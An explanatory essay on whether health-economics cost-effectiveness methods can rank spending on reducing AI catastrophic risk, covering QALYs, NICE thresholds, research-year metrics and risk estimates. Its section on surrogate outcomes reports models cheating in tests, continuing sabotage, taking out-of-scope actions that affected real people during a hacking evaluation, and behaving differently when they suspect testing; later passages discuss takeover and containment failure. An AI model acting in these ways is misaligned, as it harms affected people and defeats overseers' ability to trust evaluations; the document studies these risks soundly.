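# Can cost-effectiveness analysis be applied to reducing catastrophic risk from AI?

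## How do health economists compare costs and benefits?

Cost-effectiveness analysis compares uses of money by their cost per unit of a chosen outcome, such as a year of life. Many health systems use it to decide which treatments to fund. Some researchers and charitable funders have tried to extend it to AI safety work (research, policy and training meant to make an AI catastrophe less likely).

Suppose a funder has $100 million and three applicants. A charity wants to buy insecticide-treated bed nets to protect children from malaria, a hospital system wants to buy a new cancer drug, and a research institute wants to hire AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend. Economists have long-standing methods for measuring the health gained from nets and drugs, but alignment work aims to lower the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. To rank the three,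 the funder needs a unit that applies to all of them and an estimate of how many units $100 million would buy in each case.

Catastrophic risk from AI is the probability that advanced AI kills a large share of humanity or permanently ends human control. Developers might lose control of a system that pursues goals nobody intended, or people might use a capable system to make a weapon that kills on that scale. The definition includes outcomes short of extinction, such as a disaster that killed a third of humanity, or one in which everyone survived but no human institution could ever again overrule AI systems. It excludes job losses, fraud and biased decisions, however serious. Nobody can observe this probability directly, since a year without a catastrophe is consistent with a yearly risk of either one in ten or one in ten thousand.

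### From a drug to a ratio

Health economists measure health in quality-adjusted life-years, or QALYs. One QALY is a year of life in full health. To calculate the QALYs from a treatment, an analyst gives each state of health a weight, called its "utility", on a scale where full health is 1 and death is 0. The analyst then multiplies each weight by the number of years patients spend in that state. For example, two years at a utility of 0.5 equal one QALY.

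The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which assesses treatments for the National Health Service (NHS) in England, bases the weights on information from patients and the public (NICE, 2022). Patients describe their own health, preferably on the EQ-5D, a standard questionnaire that covers mobility, pain and three other aspects of daily life. A representative sample of the UK public values the health states by choosing between them. An extra QALY counts the same whoever receives it, with a few specified exceptions.

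Take an invented cancer drug, with averages per patient and no discounting (the practice of counting later costs and benefits for less).

| | Standard chemotherapy | New drug | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost of care | £16,000 | £40,000 | £24,000 |
| Survival | 2 years | 3 years | 1 year |
| Utility | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| QALYs | 1.20 | 1.95 | 0.75 |

The incremental cost-effectiveness ratio, or ICER, is the extra cost divided by the extra effect:

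Health economists compare a new treatment with an old one by calculating the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio (ICER), which is the difference in cost divided by the difference in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). For a new treatment that costs £24,000 more than the old one and provides 0.75 more QALYs, the ICER is £24,000 ÷ 0.75 = £32,000 per QALY gained.

An incremental ratio counts only the costs and QALYs that the drug adds. Without the drug, patients would have had 1.2 QALYs at a cost of £16,000. The drug adds 0.75 QALYs for another £24,000, or £32,000 per QALY. Dividing the drug's whole cost by its whole output (£40,000 ÷ 1.95) gives about £20,500 per QALY, which makes it look much cheaper because it includes the QALYs patients would have had anyway. When there are several options, analysts first discard any that costs more and achieves less than another, then compare each remaining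 option with the next best.

The ratio also depends on whose costs the analysis includes. NICE counts costs to the NHS and to publicly funded social care but excludes lost or gained productivity, so a patient's return to work does not improve the ratio.

### The threshold

Whether an ICER of £32,000 per QALY is acceptable depends on the threshold, which is the highest cost per unit of outcome that a decision-maker will pay. England's threshold rose in April 2026 from a range of £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY to a range of £25,000 to £35,000. NICE applies the new range to new medicines and to appraisals that were already under way.

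NICE's committees normally recommend a treatment with an ICER below £25,000 if they trust the estimate. Between £25,000 and £35,000, they also consider how certain the ICER is, any benefits the QALY misses and any effect on health inequalities. Above £35,000, they require a stronger case as the ICER rises. Treatments for very rare diseases have a separate, much higher range, which starts at £100,000. The invented drug, at £32,000, would have been just above the old range and is within the new one.

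NICE rejected Enhertu for one type of advanced breast cancer in 2024 because of its cost, then recommended it in September 2026. In trials, the drug had extended survival by about seven months. According to pharmaphorum's *NICE finally backs Enhertu for HER2-low breast cancer* (2026), the reversal followed the rise in the threshold, and NICE also credited a new set of public values for the EQ-5D, which tends to favour treatments that lengthen life. Neither change was based on new evidence about the drug's effects on patients.

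### Two grounds for a threshold

According to the Department of Health and Social Care's *NICE cost effectiveness threshold regulations* (2025), NICE began work in 1999 with no explicit threshold and in 2004 adopted a range of £20,000 to £30,000, as a pragmatic compromise that matched what its committees had been deciding. NICE did not derive this original range from data. Economists who want a firmer basis for a threshold have two options, and in England one gives a figure more than four times the other.

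Health economists can judge a treatment by comparing its benefits with the health that the money would otherwise have bought. The NHS has a fixed budget in any year, so paying for a new drug means giving up care somewhere else. A team led by the University of York estimated that each additional £12,981 the NHS spends produces one more quality-adjusted life year (QALY). The Department of Health and Social Care's *2026 Statutory Scheme for Branded Medicines* (2026) rounds this to £15,000 and describes the figure as a simplifying assumption that later studies broadly support.

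The other is what society would pay for a QALY. Officials at the Department of Health and Social Care put this at £70,000, using research on how much people will pay to avoid risks of death.

The choice between the two can reverse a decision. Suppose giving the invented drug to 1,000 NHS patients gains them 750 QALYs at an extra cost of £24 million. Spent elsewhere in the NHS at £15,000 per QALY, that money would have produced 1,600 QALYs, so the drug leaves the population 850 QALYs worse off. But at £70,000 per QALY, the drug's 750 QALYs are worth £52.5 million, more than twice the cost. A government can use the larger figure to help decide whether to enlarge the health budget, but it is a poor guide to spending a fixed budget. Even a government with an extra £24 million would get more health by spending it on ordinary NHS care than on this drug.

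Net health benefit is the QALYs gained minus the QALYs displaced. *Avoiding opportunity cost neglect in cost-effectiveness analysis for health technology assessment* treats comparing an ICER with a threshold as the same calculation rearranged. NICE asks for net health benefit at both ends of its threshold range. For the invented drug, it is −0.21 QALYs per patient at £25,000 and +0.06 at £35,000. Because the result changes from a loss to a gain within the range, a committee has to use its judgement on such a drug.

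*Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative* (Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues, 2026) criticises the 2026 increase, arguing that a threshold should measure only displaced health, which would put it near £13,000. It attributes the increase to trade negotiations with the United States and pressure from drug companies. It also cites an estimate that the drugs the UK funded between 2000 and 2020, under the lower threshold, caused a net loss of about 1.25 million QALYs across the population.

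Ministers replied, in effect, that health is not their only aim. The Department of Health and Social Care argued that an elected government should decide how much public money goes on medicines, and should be free to consider drug industry investment too. NICE accepts that the level of spending is for government to decide, and expects to approve three to five more medicines a year. *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say* (Marshall, 2026) reported the industry's own estimate of who gains. Neither figure addresses the critics' concern about patients who lose other care. If the goal is to get the most health from a fixed budget, the critics are right, and the current range is best understood as a price set for political reasons.

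Like the NHS, the funder with $100 million has a limited budget, so money given to one applicant cannot go to the others. The relevant threshold for that funder is what the best rejected applicant would have achieved.

### Putting the outcome into money

Cost-benefit analysis values outcomes in money instead of QALYs, so an analyst can subtract costs from benefits. People use the terms "cost-effectiveness analysis" and "cost-benefit analysis" loosely. In *Consolidated Health Economic Evaluation Reporting Standards 2022 (CHEERS 2022) statement*, a guideline on what published evaluations should report, Husereau, Drummond and colleagues (2022) recommend keeping "cost-benefit analysis" for studies that value health outcomes in money.

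Converting QALYs into money helps when a project has effects of different kinds, such as better health for patients and lower costs for businesses, but it is easy to get wrong. The Department of Health and Social Care gives the example of a project that costs the NHS £15 million and yields 1,200 QALYs, worth £84 million at £70,000 each. Taking £15 million from the NHS budget means other patients lose 1,000 QALYs, worth £70 million, so the net benefit is 200 QALYs, or £14 million. Simply subtracting the £15 million from the £84 million would wrongly give a net benefit of £69 million.

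To put a price on deaths, economists usually use the value of a statistical life, which is the amount of money governments assign to preventing one expected death. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life in that group is $10 million. Economists infer such amounts from surveys and from the extra wages people earn in dangerous jobs, and the actual figure in the United States is also about $10 million. This figure applies to small changes in risk spread over many people. It does not measure what a person would pay to escape certain death or what anyone's life is worth.

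Cost-effectiveness analysis only partly avoids putting a price on life, though some people prefer it because it seems to avoid this entirely. An ICER can rank treatments without a price, but deciding whether to buy a treatment requires a threshold, and a threshold of £35,000 per QALY is a price. The analyst can still measure cost-effectiveness and leave setting that price to whoever is responsible for the budget.

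### What the method needs

The calculation for the invented drug used six inputs, and a clinical trial would have supplied only some of them.

| Input | In the drug example | Does a drug trial supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | QALYs | In part. Patients in the trial report their health; the public supplies the values |
| Measured effect | 0.75 QALYs gained | Yes, for as long as the trial follows patients |
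| Cost | £24,000 extra | In part. A trial can record the care that patients use; prices come from the NHS |
| Comparator | Standard chemotherapy | Yes, if the control group received the care that NHS patients get now |
| Threshold | £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY | No |
| Time horizon | The patient's lifetime | No. Trials usually end sooner |

The checklist by Husereau and colleagues has 28 items, including the comparators, time horizon, outcomes and costs. It has no item for the cost-effectiveness threshold, which is up to the decision-maker rather than the researchers.

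Of the six, the measured effect is the hardest to obtain without a randomised trial. In such a trial, patients are assigned a drug at random, so researchers can attribute a difference in survival to the drug rather than to differences between the patients. Randomised trials have also tested bed nets, by comparing villages that had them with villages that did not. No such trial has measured the effect of alignment work on catastrophe, and it is hard to see what the control group would be.

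Even for drugs, trials are usually shorter than the period the analysis has to cover. NICE asks for a time horizon long enough to capture every important difference between the options, which usually means a lifetime when a treatment changes how long people live. If a trial followed patients for two years and some of them live for ten, analysts have to estimate the other eight with a statistical model. NICE therefore asks them to model several scenarios, including one in which the drug has no further benefit once patients stop taking it, and analysts test how much the ICER changes under different assumptions. When the evidence on a promising medicine is still too uncertain for a decision, the NHS can pay for it for up to five years while researchers collect more evidence.

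## What outcome should be measured when no catastrophe has happened?

Researchers testing the hypothetical cancer drug could count how many patients died, but an analyst evaluating AI safety work can't count the catastrophes it prevented. The analyst has to measure something else, and there are four main candidates.

| Outcome | What an analyst can observe | What the analyst must assume |
|---|---|---|
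| Basis points of catastrophic risk | Nothing directly | The work's whole effect on the probability |
| Expected life-years or QALYs | Population, life expectancy and current health | The same effect, plus how many people a catastrophe would kill and how survivors would live |
| Research output | Researchers trained, hours worked, papers, citations | That the research is relevant, that developers use it and that using it lowers the risk |
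| Model behaviour | How often an AI system cheats or breaks rules in tests | That it behaves the same way outside tests, and that fewer such acts mean a lower risk |

A basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point, so a grant that cut catastrophic risk from 10% to 9.99% would have reduced the risk by one basis point. The unit works equally well for research, policy and training, and it measures what the funder cares about. But nobody can observe the probability, so the figure has to come from someone's judgement.

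Converting the result to life-years makes it comparable with estimates for bed nets. Suppose a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive, who have 40 years left on average. Lowering its probability by one basis point would then prevent 800,000 expected deaths and save 32 million expected life-years, before any discounting. This conversion adds assumptions but no evidence about the work. Life-years are also a poor measure of a catastrophe in which everyone survives but humans permanently lose control of AI systems, since the number of life-years lost could be zero. QALYs do not solve this problem, because losing control of AI is not a state of health.

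Research output and model behaviour are further from the outcome that matters, but people can measure them.

### The quality-adjusted research year

The closest copy of the QALY is the quality-adjusted research year (QARY), from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco. Its paper *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023) defines one QARY as a year of full-time work (40 hours a week for 50 weeks) by a research scientist of average ability in machine learning. The scientist works now, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the ability of AI models to resist inputs designed to fool them.

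Three weights adjust for work that differs from this standard. "Scientist-equivalence" depends on the type of researcher. CAIS counts an hour of a professor's work as 10 hours of a scientist's, and an hour of an engineer's or PhD student's work as 0.1 hours. "Ability" is measured relative to the machine learning average, and "relevance" is measured relative to adversarial robustness. CAIS gives a relevance of 10 to research on trojans (hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers) and a relevance of 0 to topics it thinks have little to do with safety.

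The model adds up each participant's research over 60 years:

QARYs per participant = scientist-equivalence × ability × ∫₀⁶⁰ (labour × relevance × productivity × time discount × probability of staying in AI) dt

The benefit of a programme is the expected QARYs with it minus the expected QARYs without it, just as an ICER counts only the QALYs that a drug adds. CAIS illustrates this with a $200,000 programme for ten undergraduates, each with a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist. Those who do will work from year 2 to year 60, on adversarial robustness if the programme runs and on something irrelevant to safety if it doesn't. Ignoring discounting, the programme adds 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 expected QARYs per student, or 11.6 in total, which is 58 QARYs per $1 million.

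CAIS then applied the full model to seven real or representative programmes. Three took place at NeurIPS or a similar machine learning conference.

| Programme | Cost | QARYs added | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship (ten days, high school students) | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| ML Safety Scholars, or MLSS (undergraduate course) | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
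| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge (prize competition) | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| NeurIPS workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| NeurIPS social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

For comparison, CAIS estimated 170 QARYs per $1 million for paying an exceptionally able scientist to study trojans for a year, and 35 for supporting an equally able PhD student for five years.

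The best result in the table is more than 6,000 times the worst. Much of this gap comes from cost per person, since the social event cost about $15 per person. At that price, roughly 350 people attended, and the event would have to lead each of them to add about 0.4 QARYs, or five months of average research, which is hard to believe. CAIS also warns that social events do not scale well, so a funder could not spend $100 million on them at anything like this cost-effectiveness. The Atlas Fellowship, at the other end of the table, had aims besides technical safety research that the model does not count.

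The inputs are weak, as CAIS admits. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* calls them "first-pass guesses" and says that most came second-hand, after brief thought. Relevance matters most, because switching between two plausible views of which topics are relevant can change a programme's result a thousandfold. The ranking of the three conference programmes is more robust than this suggests, because it depends mainly on cost per participant and participants' seniority.

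CAIS did not estimate basis points directly because it decided that this would require strong assumptions about how research lowers risk. An organisation can check how many researchers a programme reaches and what they go on to study, and it can learn from the results within a few years. However, QARYs exclude work by politicians, lobbyists and military leaders, and the model ignores interactions between programmes. CAIS suggests that a funder could set an exchange rate between QARYs and other goods, or model how QARYs translate into basis points.

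QARYs also resemble QALYs only loosely, despite the similar name. A QALY measures health, the outcome a health system is meant to produce, whereas a QARY measures an input. Its medical equivalent would be a year of a doctor's work, weighted by the doctor's skill and specialty. CAIS staff largely set the relevance weights for QARYs, while the weights for QALYs are set by a sample of the public.

### Research now or research later

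A conference workshop affects research immediately, while a course for undergraduates affects it years later. CAIS values a research year 20% less for each year it is delayed. A research year that starts in eight years, roughly the time a third-year undergraduate needs to finish a PhD, is therefore worth 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17 of one that starts today. Together with adjustments for productivity and for people leaving the field, this discount reduces the estimate for undergraduate stipends from 18,000 QARYs per $1 million to 340.

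The rate is based on a view about how research fields grow, not on whether a later year of life should count for less. CAIS argues that new fields often grow exponentially, so someone who joins a field of three people can shape it far more than someone who joins a field of 300. CAIS suggests that if mechanistic interpretability (working out how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour) had begun a year earlier, it might now have 20% more researchers.

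Other researchers might think the most useful safety work needs more advanced models that don't exist yet. Someone with this view might think research becomes 20% more valuable with each year of delay, so that one research year today is worth only 0.23 research years eight years from now. Research done eight years from now is worth about 26 times as much on this view as on CAIS's. This raises the value of student programmes relative to conference programmes, and at very low discount rates the undergraduate stipends rank first of all seven.

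The model has no term for AI speeding up research, which has become a complication since 2023. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that AI has made AI research at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, about 1.9 times as fast. When AI does part of the research, a unit defined by 2,000 hours of human work is harder to interpret, and it is even harder to forecast what a student's work will be worth in 2031.

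### What training programmes have measured since

Most programmes that train AI safety researchers now report simpler figures than QARYs. One of the more open is MATS, a fellowship that pairs new researchers with established mentors. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* reports that its 446 fellows have co-authored more than 150 papers with over 7,400 citations, and that about 80% of alumni work in AI safety or security. To calculate the fellowship's benefit, an analyst also needs to know what the same people would have done without it.

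The usual approach is to ask alumni how a program helped them. In a 2025 survey of 123 MATS alumni, 32 said the fellowship improved their research or technical skills, and 30 said it strengthened their CVs. MATS treats the survey as an upper bound on its impact because successful alumni are more likely to reply.

Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, audited 17 programmes, including MATS, and found that none had published any comparison group. Two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, and one gave a full cost per outcome. By the audit's count, at least $70 million has gone into such programmes. Thomas-Walters was struck that 30% of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, since people that motivated might have entered the field anyway. Also, if an employer would otherwise have hired someone equally good, the programme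 has changed who does the work without adding to it.

Funders have similar gaps. Asya, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, reports that its capacity-building team gave away more than $150 million in 2025. In the team's 2023 survey of 329 people who were working on global catastrophic risks or likely to, 60% named a programme it had funded among the four biggest influences on their careers. This is good evidence that the programmes matter to people who stay in the field, but it cannot show how many others attended and left, or how many would have entered the field another way. Asya thinks capacity-building is more valuable than direct research, but offers this as an intuition and says there is no rigorous method behind it.

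Thomas-Walters proposes a cheap improvement, which is to compare applicants who scored just above a programme's cutoff with those who scored just below it. Programmes score their applicants and reject most of them, but the scores are too imprecise to separate people near the cutoff, so the two groups should be very similar. If those who got in are more likely to be working full-time on AI safety 18 months later, the programme probably caused the difference. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design and have used it to study research grants and start-up accelerators. Most programmes are too small to get a clear result alone, so they would have to pool their data.

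Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, replied that its main aim is to get talented people into the field faster, and objected to another commenter's suggestion of admitting applicants at random. He said that random admission might waste volunteer mentors' time and that the results would take 6 to 18 months. Thomas-Walters answered that a study of past applicants would not change any cohort, which seems a decisive answer for the near-miss design.

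A stronger objection, from someone who has worked with ML4Good, which runs training camps, is that the best three people in a cohort may achieve more than everyone else combined, and a comparison of applicants near the admission cutoff never includes them. Thomas-Walters thinks such people would often succeed without help, but accepts that the design measures only the effect on borderline applicants. A funder could use it to decide whether to pay for ten more places, but it would be less useful for deciding whether the programme should exist. After the audit appeared, ML4Good published its own assessment, with a response rate and a full cost per outcome, and said it would aim to add a comparison group for its next cohort.

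Even a clearly positive result would show only that more people work on AI safety. Kidd pointed out that nobody can observe the reduction in existential risk in the near term, and that proxy measures could be highly misleading.

### How medicine tests a stand-in

Medicine has long dealt with this problem by measuring surrogate outcomes, which stand in for the outcomes that matter, as blood pressure does for strokes. Surrogates make trials shorter and cheaper, because blood pressure changes within weeks, while strokes may take years to occur.

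A surrogate can correlate with the real outcome and still mislead. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because survivors who had more of these heartbeats were more likely to die. The drugs did suppress irregular heartbeats. Then the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of them, encainide and flecainide, with a placebo. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients taking the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking the placebo.

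NICE therefore distinguishes three levels of evidence for a surrogate. The lowest is a plausible biological mechanism. Above that are observational studies in which people with better results on the surrogate also have better final outcomes. The highest is randomised trials in which treatments that improve the surrogate also improve the final outcome, by an amount that the change in the surrogate predicts. Irregular heartbeats met the two lower standards but failed the highest. Blood pressure meets all three, since larger falls in blood pressure led to fewer strokes in trials of many drugs.

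By this standard, every surrogate for catastrophic risk from AI is at the lowest level. Better research or better-behaved models plausibly make a catastrophe less likely, but there are no past catastrophes to check this against, and no trial could use catastrophe as its outcome. Analysts can still run a weaker check by testing whether a surrogate predicts smaller harms that do happen.

### Do falling rates of misbehaviour mean falling risk?

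The best-documented surrogate is how often AI models misbehave in tests. Developers publish these rates in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model. Anthropic published the card for Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, in April 2026. *Overview*, an independent summary of the card, puts the model's rate of destructive actions at 0.8%, down from 25% two generations earlier. *Section 4a* of the same summary covers tests in which models operated a computer's graphical interface under a prompt meant to discourage cheating. Mythos Preview cheated 3.8% of the time, compared with 20.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 31.6% for Claude Opus 4.6.

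Yet the card also described Mythos Preview as posing the greatest alignment-related risk of any Anthropic model so far, because a more capable model can do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves. Both can be true because a rate of misbehaviour leaves out how much the model is used and how severe the harm is. To illustrate with invented numbers, a fall from 25% to 0.8% is a 31-fold reduction, but if people gave the new model ten times as much work and each destructive action did ten times as much damage, the expected damage would still more than triple.

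A test of the next model, Claude Mythos 5, provided an accidental check on the surrogate. Anthropic's system card *Claude Fable 5* (June 2026) rated Mythos 5's behaviour as roughly level with that of Claude Opus 4.8, slightly worse than that of Mythos Preview and better than that of all other earlier Claude models. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tested Mythos 5's hacking skills. In 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations.

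UK AISI had given the model internet access, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off, so the 9 in 43 figure doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary use. But it would have been hard to predict what happened in July from the good scores in June. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 raised the company's assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents.

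Outside measurements do not show a steady fall either. When UK AISI tested whether models would continue an act of sabotage, Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time, compared with 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 3% for Opus 4.6 and 0% for Opus 4.7.

Rates of misbehaviour are also hard to interpret when a model can tell that it is being tested. Anthropic uses tools that read a model's internal states to judge when awareness of a test has affected its choices. cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) reports that this happened in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In December, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warned that several properties that allow AI systems to be monitored are weakening. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, citing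 that work in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reported that Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs of one pre-release test.

A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it, and a model that suspects a test may still behave as it would elsewhere. But awareness alone could lower the measured rate of misbehaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of runs when it suspects a test and in 5% when it does not. If it suspects a test half the time, evaluators will measure a rate of 3%. If its successor has the same tendencies but suspects a test 96% of the time, they will measure about 1.2%. The measured rate would fall by more than half even though both models behave the same way when they think their actions are real. To correct for this, an analyst would need to know how much awareness changes behaviour, and cheema finds that Anthropic offers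 little or no estimate of this for Mythos 5.2.

Bad results are therefore more informative than good ones. In the July incident, Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that its justifications for this were invalid. In replications, the model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A low rate of such behaviour deserves less weight, since it could mean either that the model is safer or that it recognises tests more often.

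Anthropic has argued that its tests can support a stronger conclusion. According to Redwood Research, the company argued in April that its assessment would probably have detected it if Mythos Preview had been coherently misaligned (consistently pursuing goals its developers did not intend). This is a reasonable argument about one model at one time, and it draws on more evidence than a single rate, but it does not establish how much a given fall in misbehaviour reduces the risk of catastrophe. Mowshowitz tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment in Mythos 5.2 is low, but describes the final step from Anthropic's test data to its risk categories as "a function of vibes". An analyst would have to make the same kind of judgement to convert a fall in misbehaviour from 25% to 0.8% into basis points of catastrophic risk.

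## How much does alignment work lower the probability of catastrophe?

The hypothetical cancer drug added 0.75 QALYs per patient, and most of the evidence for that figure came from a randomised trial. For alignment work, the equivalent figure is the number of basis points by which it lowers catastrophic risk. No trial can measure this, because researchers can't compare the world with a copy in which nobody did the work.

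A grant's effect on the risk of catastrophe would be hard to measure even if researchers could experiment on many copies of the world. Suppose the risk is 10% and a grant lowers it to 9.99%. To detect that difference by the usual standards of a drug trial, researchers would need about 140 million worlds with the grant and another 140 million without it.

### What medicine does without a trial

Health economists often lack a trial too, because a disease is rare or its worst effects take decades to appear. They then rely mainly on structured surveys of experts or on models built from quantities that someone has measured.

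In structured expert elicitation, an analyst defines a quantity precisely, such as the share of patients who will be alive after ten years. Each expert privately gives a best guess and a range, and the analyst combines the answers. In some versions, the experts discuss their reasons and then revise their answers. In others, the analyst asks test questions with known answers and gives more weight to experts who do well on them.

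Expert elicitation works best when the experts have seen many similar cases. An oncologist may have treated hundreds of patients with the same cancer, but nobody has seen an AI catastrophe, so the test questions have to be about something else. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, has nevertheless tried elicitation on AI policy. It worked with the Future of Life Institute's policy team to ask specialists and professional forecasters which developments would make each of four scenarios for 2030 more likely.

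The human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccine is a good example of modelling from parts. The original trials were too short to count cervical cancers, so researchers measured infections and precancerous lesions. Modellers combined those results with what doctors already knew about how often lesions become cancer. Researchers later confirmed from cancer registries that cervical cancer had fallen sharply among vaccinated women.

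Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, applied the same idea to AI. They drew a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to show which combinations of failures would cause an accident at, say, a nuclear power station. In their tree, a catastrophe requires six conditions. They gave no probabilities because they thought many were too uncertain, so the numbers here are invented.

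| Condition | Invented probability, if the conditions above it hold |
|---|---|
| An AI that improves itself could become superintelligent | 0.9 |
| Someone builds such an AI | 0.8 |
| Containment fails | 0.5 |
| Human attempts to make its goals safe fail | 0.4 |
| The AI does not make its own goals safe | 0.9 |
| Nothing deters it from acting on them | 0.9 |
| **All six (the product)** | **0.117** |

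Alignment work mainly affects the fourth condition. If it lowers the probability of that condition from 0.4 to 0.3, the product falls from 11.7% to 8.7%, a reduction of about 290 basis points.

The fall from 0.4 to 0.3 is still a guess, but alignment researchers may have some evidence on this narrower question. The analyst also has to estimate each probability on the assumption that the earlier conditions hold, because the conditions are not independent. For example, an AI that can hide unsafe goals from its developers is probably better than average at escaping containment.

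A fault tree also covers only the routes to catastrophe that its designers include. Barrett and Baum modelled only an AI that seizes control, and did not count the loss of control as a catastrophe in itself. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* used a scenario model that covers more routes, and estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe at about 6% from losing control of an advanced AI and about 12% from all causes related to such systems. On those figures, research that only prevented loss of control could remove at most about half of the risk.

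### How large is the risk to begin with?

Many estimates of what safety work achieves are proportional, so the absolute reduction in risk depends on the baseline. Informed people have given baselines of both 10% and 0.38%. Cutting the risk by a tenth lowers it by 100 basis points if the baseline is 10%, but by fewer than 4 if it is 0.38%.

The most widely cited figures come from surveys of AI researchers. In 2023, Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and their co-authors surveyed 2,778 of them, using several versions of a question about extinction. One version asked for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 researchers answered it, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave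 very high probabilities. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, ran the survey again in December 2024. Globaia's *How It Could Go*, which compiles such estimates, reports that the median among 1,580 researchers had doubled to 10%.

Forecasting tournaments have produced lower figures. In 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events, about extinction. The superforecasters gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the experts gave it 3%. Globaia converts these to yearly risks of about 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 2,500. It can't convert the researchers' 10%, because the survey question didn't specify a date.

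The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, gives a much higher figure. In a worked example from *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a full-speed "takeoff" lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover. Takeoff here means the period between AI that fully automates coding and AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

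| Who | Event | Period or condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Human extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Human extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | No date | 5% (median) |
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | No date | 10% (median) |
| Samotsvety Forecasting, 2022 | Takeover by misaligned AI | By 2100 | 25% |
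| AI Futures Project, 2026 | Irreversible AI takeover | During a full-speed takeoff | 75% |

The answer also depends heavily on who you ask. When the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience a similar question beforehand, the median answer fell between 40% and 60%. People who attend such an event are presumably more worried about AI risk than most.

Some researchers object to the surveys altogether. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher who took part in one and regretted it, said the survey invited speculation about extinction without specifying a mechanism. Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers are concerned about the risk. The surveys are good evidence that many people in the field take the risk seriously, but building AI systems doesn't train people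 to estimate the probability of an unprecedented event.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the question that researchers had been asked. The models' answer matches the researchers' latest median, but it is not independent evidence, because models are trained on text that discusses these surveys.

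### Conditional and unconditional risk

The 75% applies only if companies develop AI at full speed throughout the takeoff. The researchers' 10% is unconditional, so it averages over all futures, including those in which progress stalls or governments slow it down. Someone can consistently believe both figures only if they think the probability of a full-speed takeoff is at most 0.10 ÷ 0.75, or about 13%.

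Mixing the two kinds of figure gives absurd results. Lifland and colleagues suggest that good regulation could reduce the 75% to around 40%, a fall of 35 percentage points. An analyst who subtracted 35 points from a baseline of 10% would get a negative probability. The analyst should instead multiply the 35 points by the chance that a full-speed takeoff would otherwise happen. If that chance is 13%, the regulation lowers the unconditional risk by about 4.7 points.

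Another problem with unconditional estimates is that the researchers who give them presumably expect alignment research to continue. An estimate of 10% therefore already includes whatever good that research will do. It is the right baseline for evaluating an extra grant, but not for estimating what the whole field achieves. That requires a comparison with a world with no alignment research, where the risk would presumably be higher, and none of the surveys asked about that case.

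### From a baseline to a reduction

Analysts have estimated this reduction in three ways. Some, such as the economist Charles Jones, assume a response curve, a formula in which risk falls as spending rises. Others estimate how much the whole field of AI safety lowers the risk, then assign each researcher or dollar a share of the total. Still others judge the risk with and without a particular policy.

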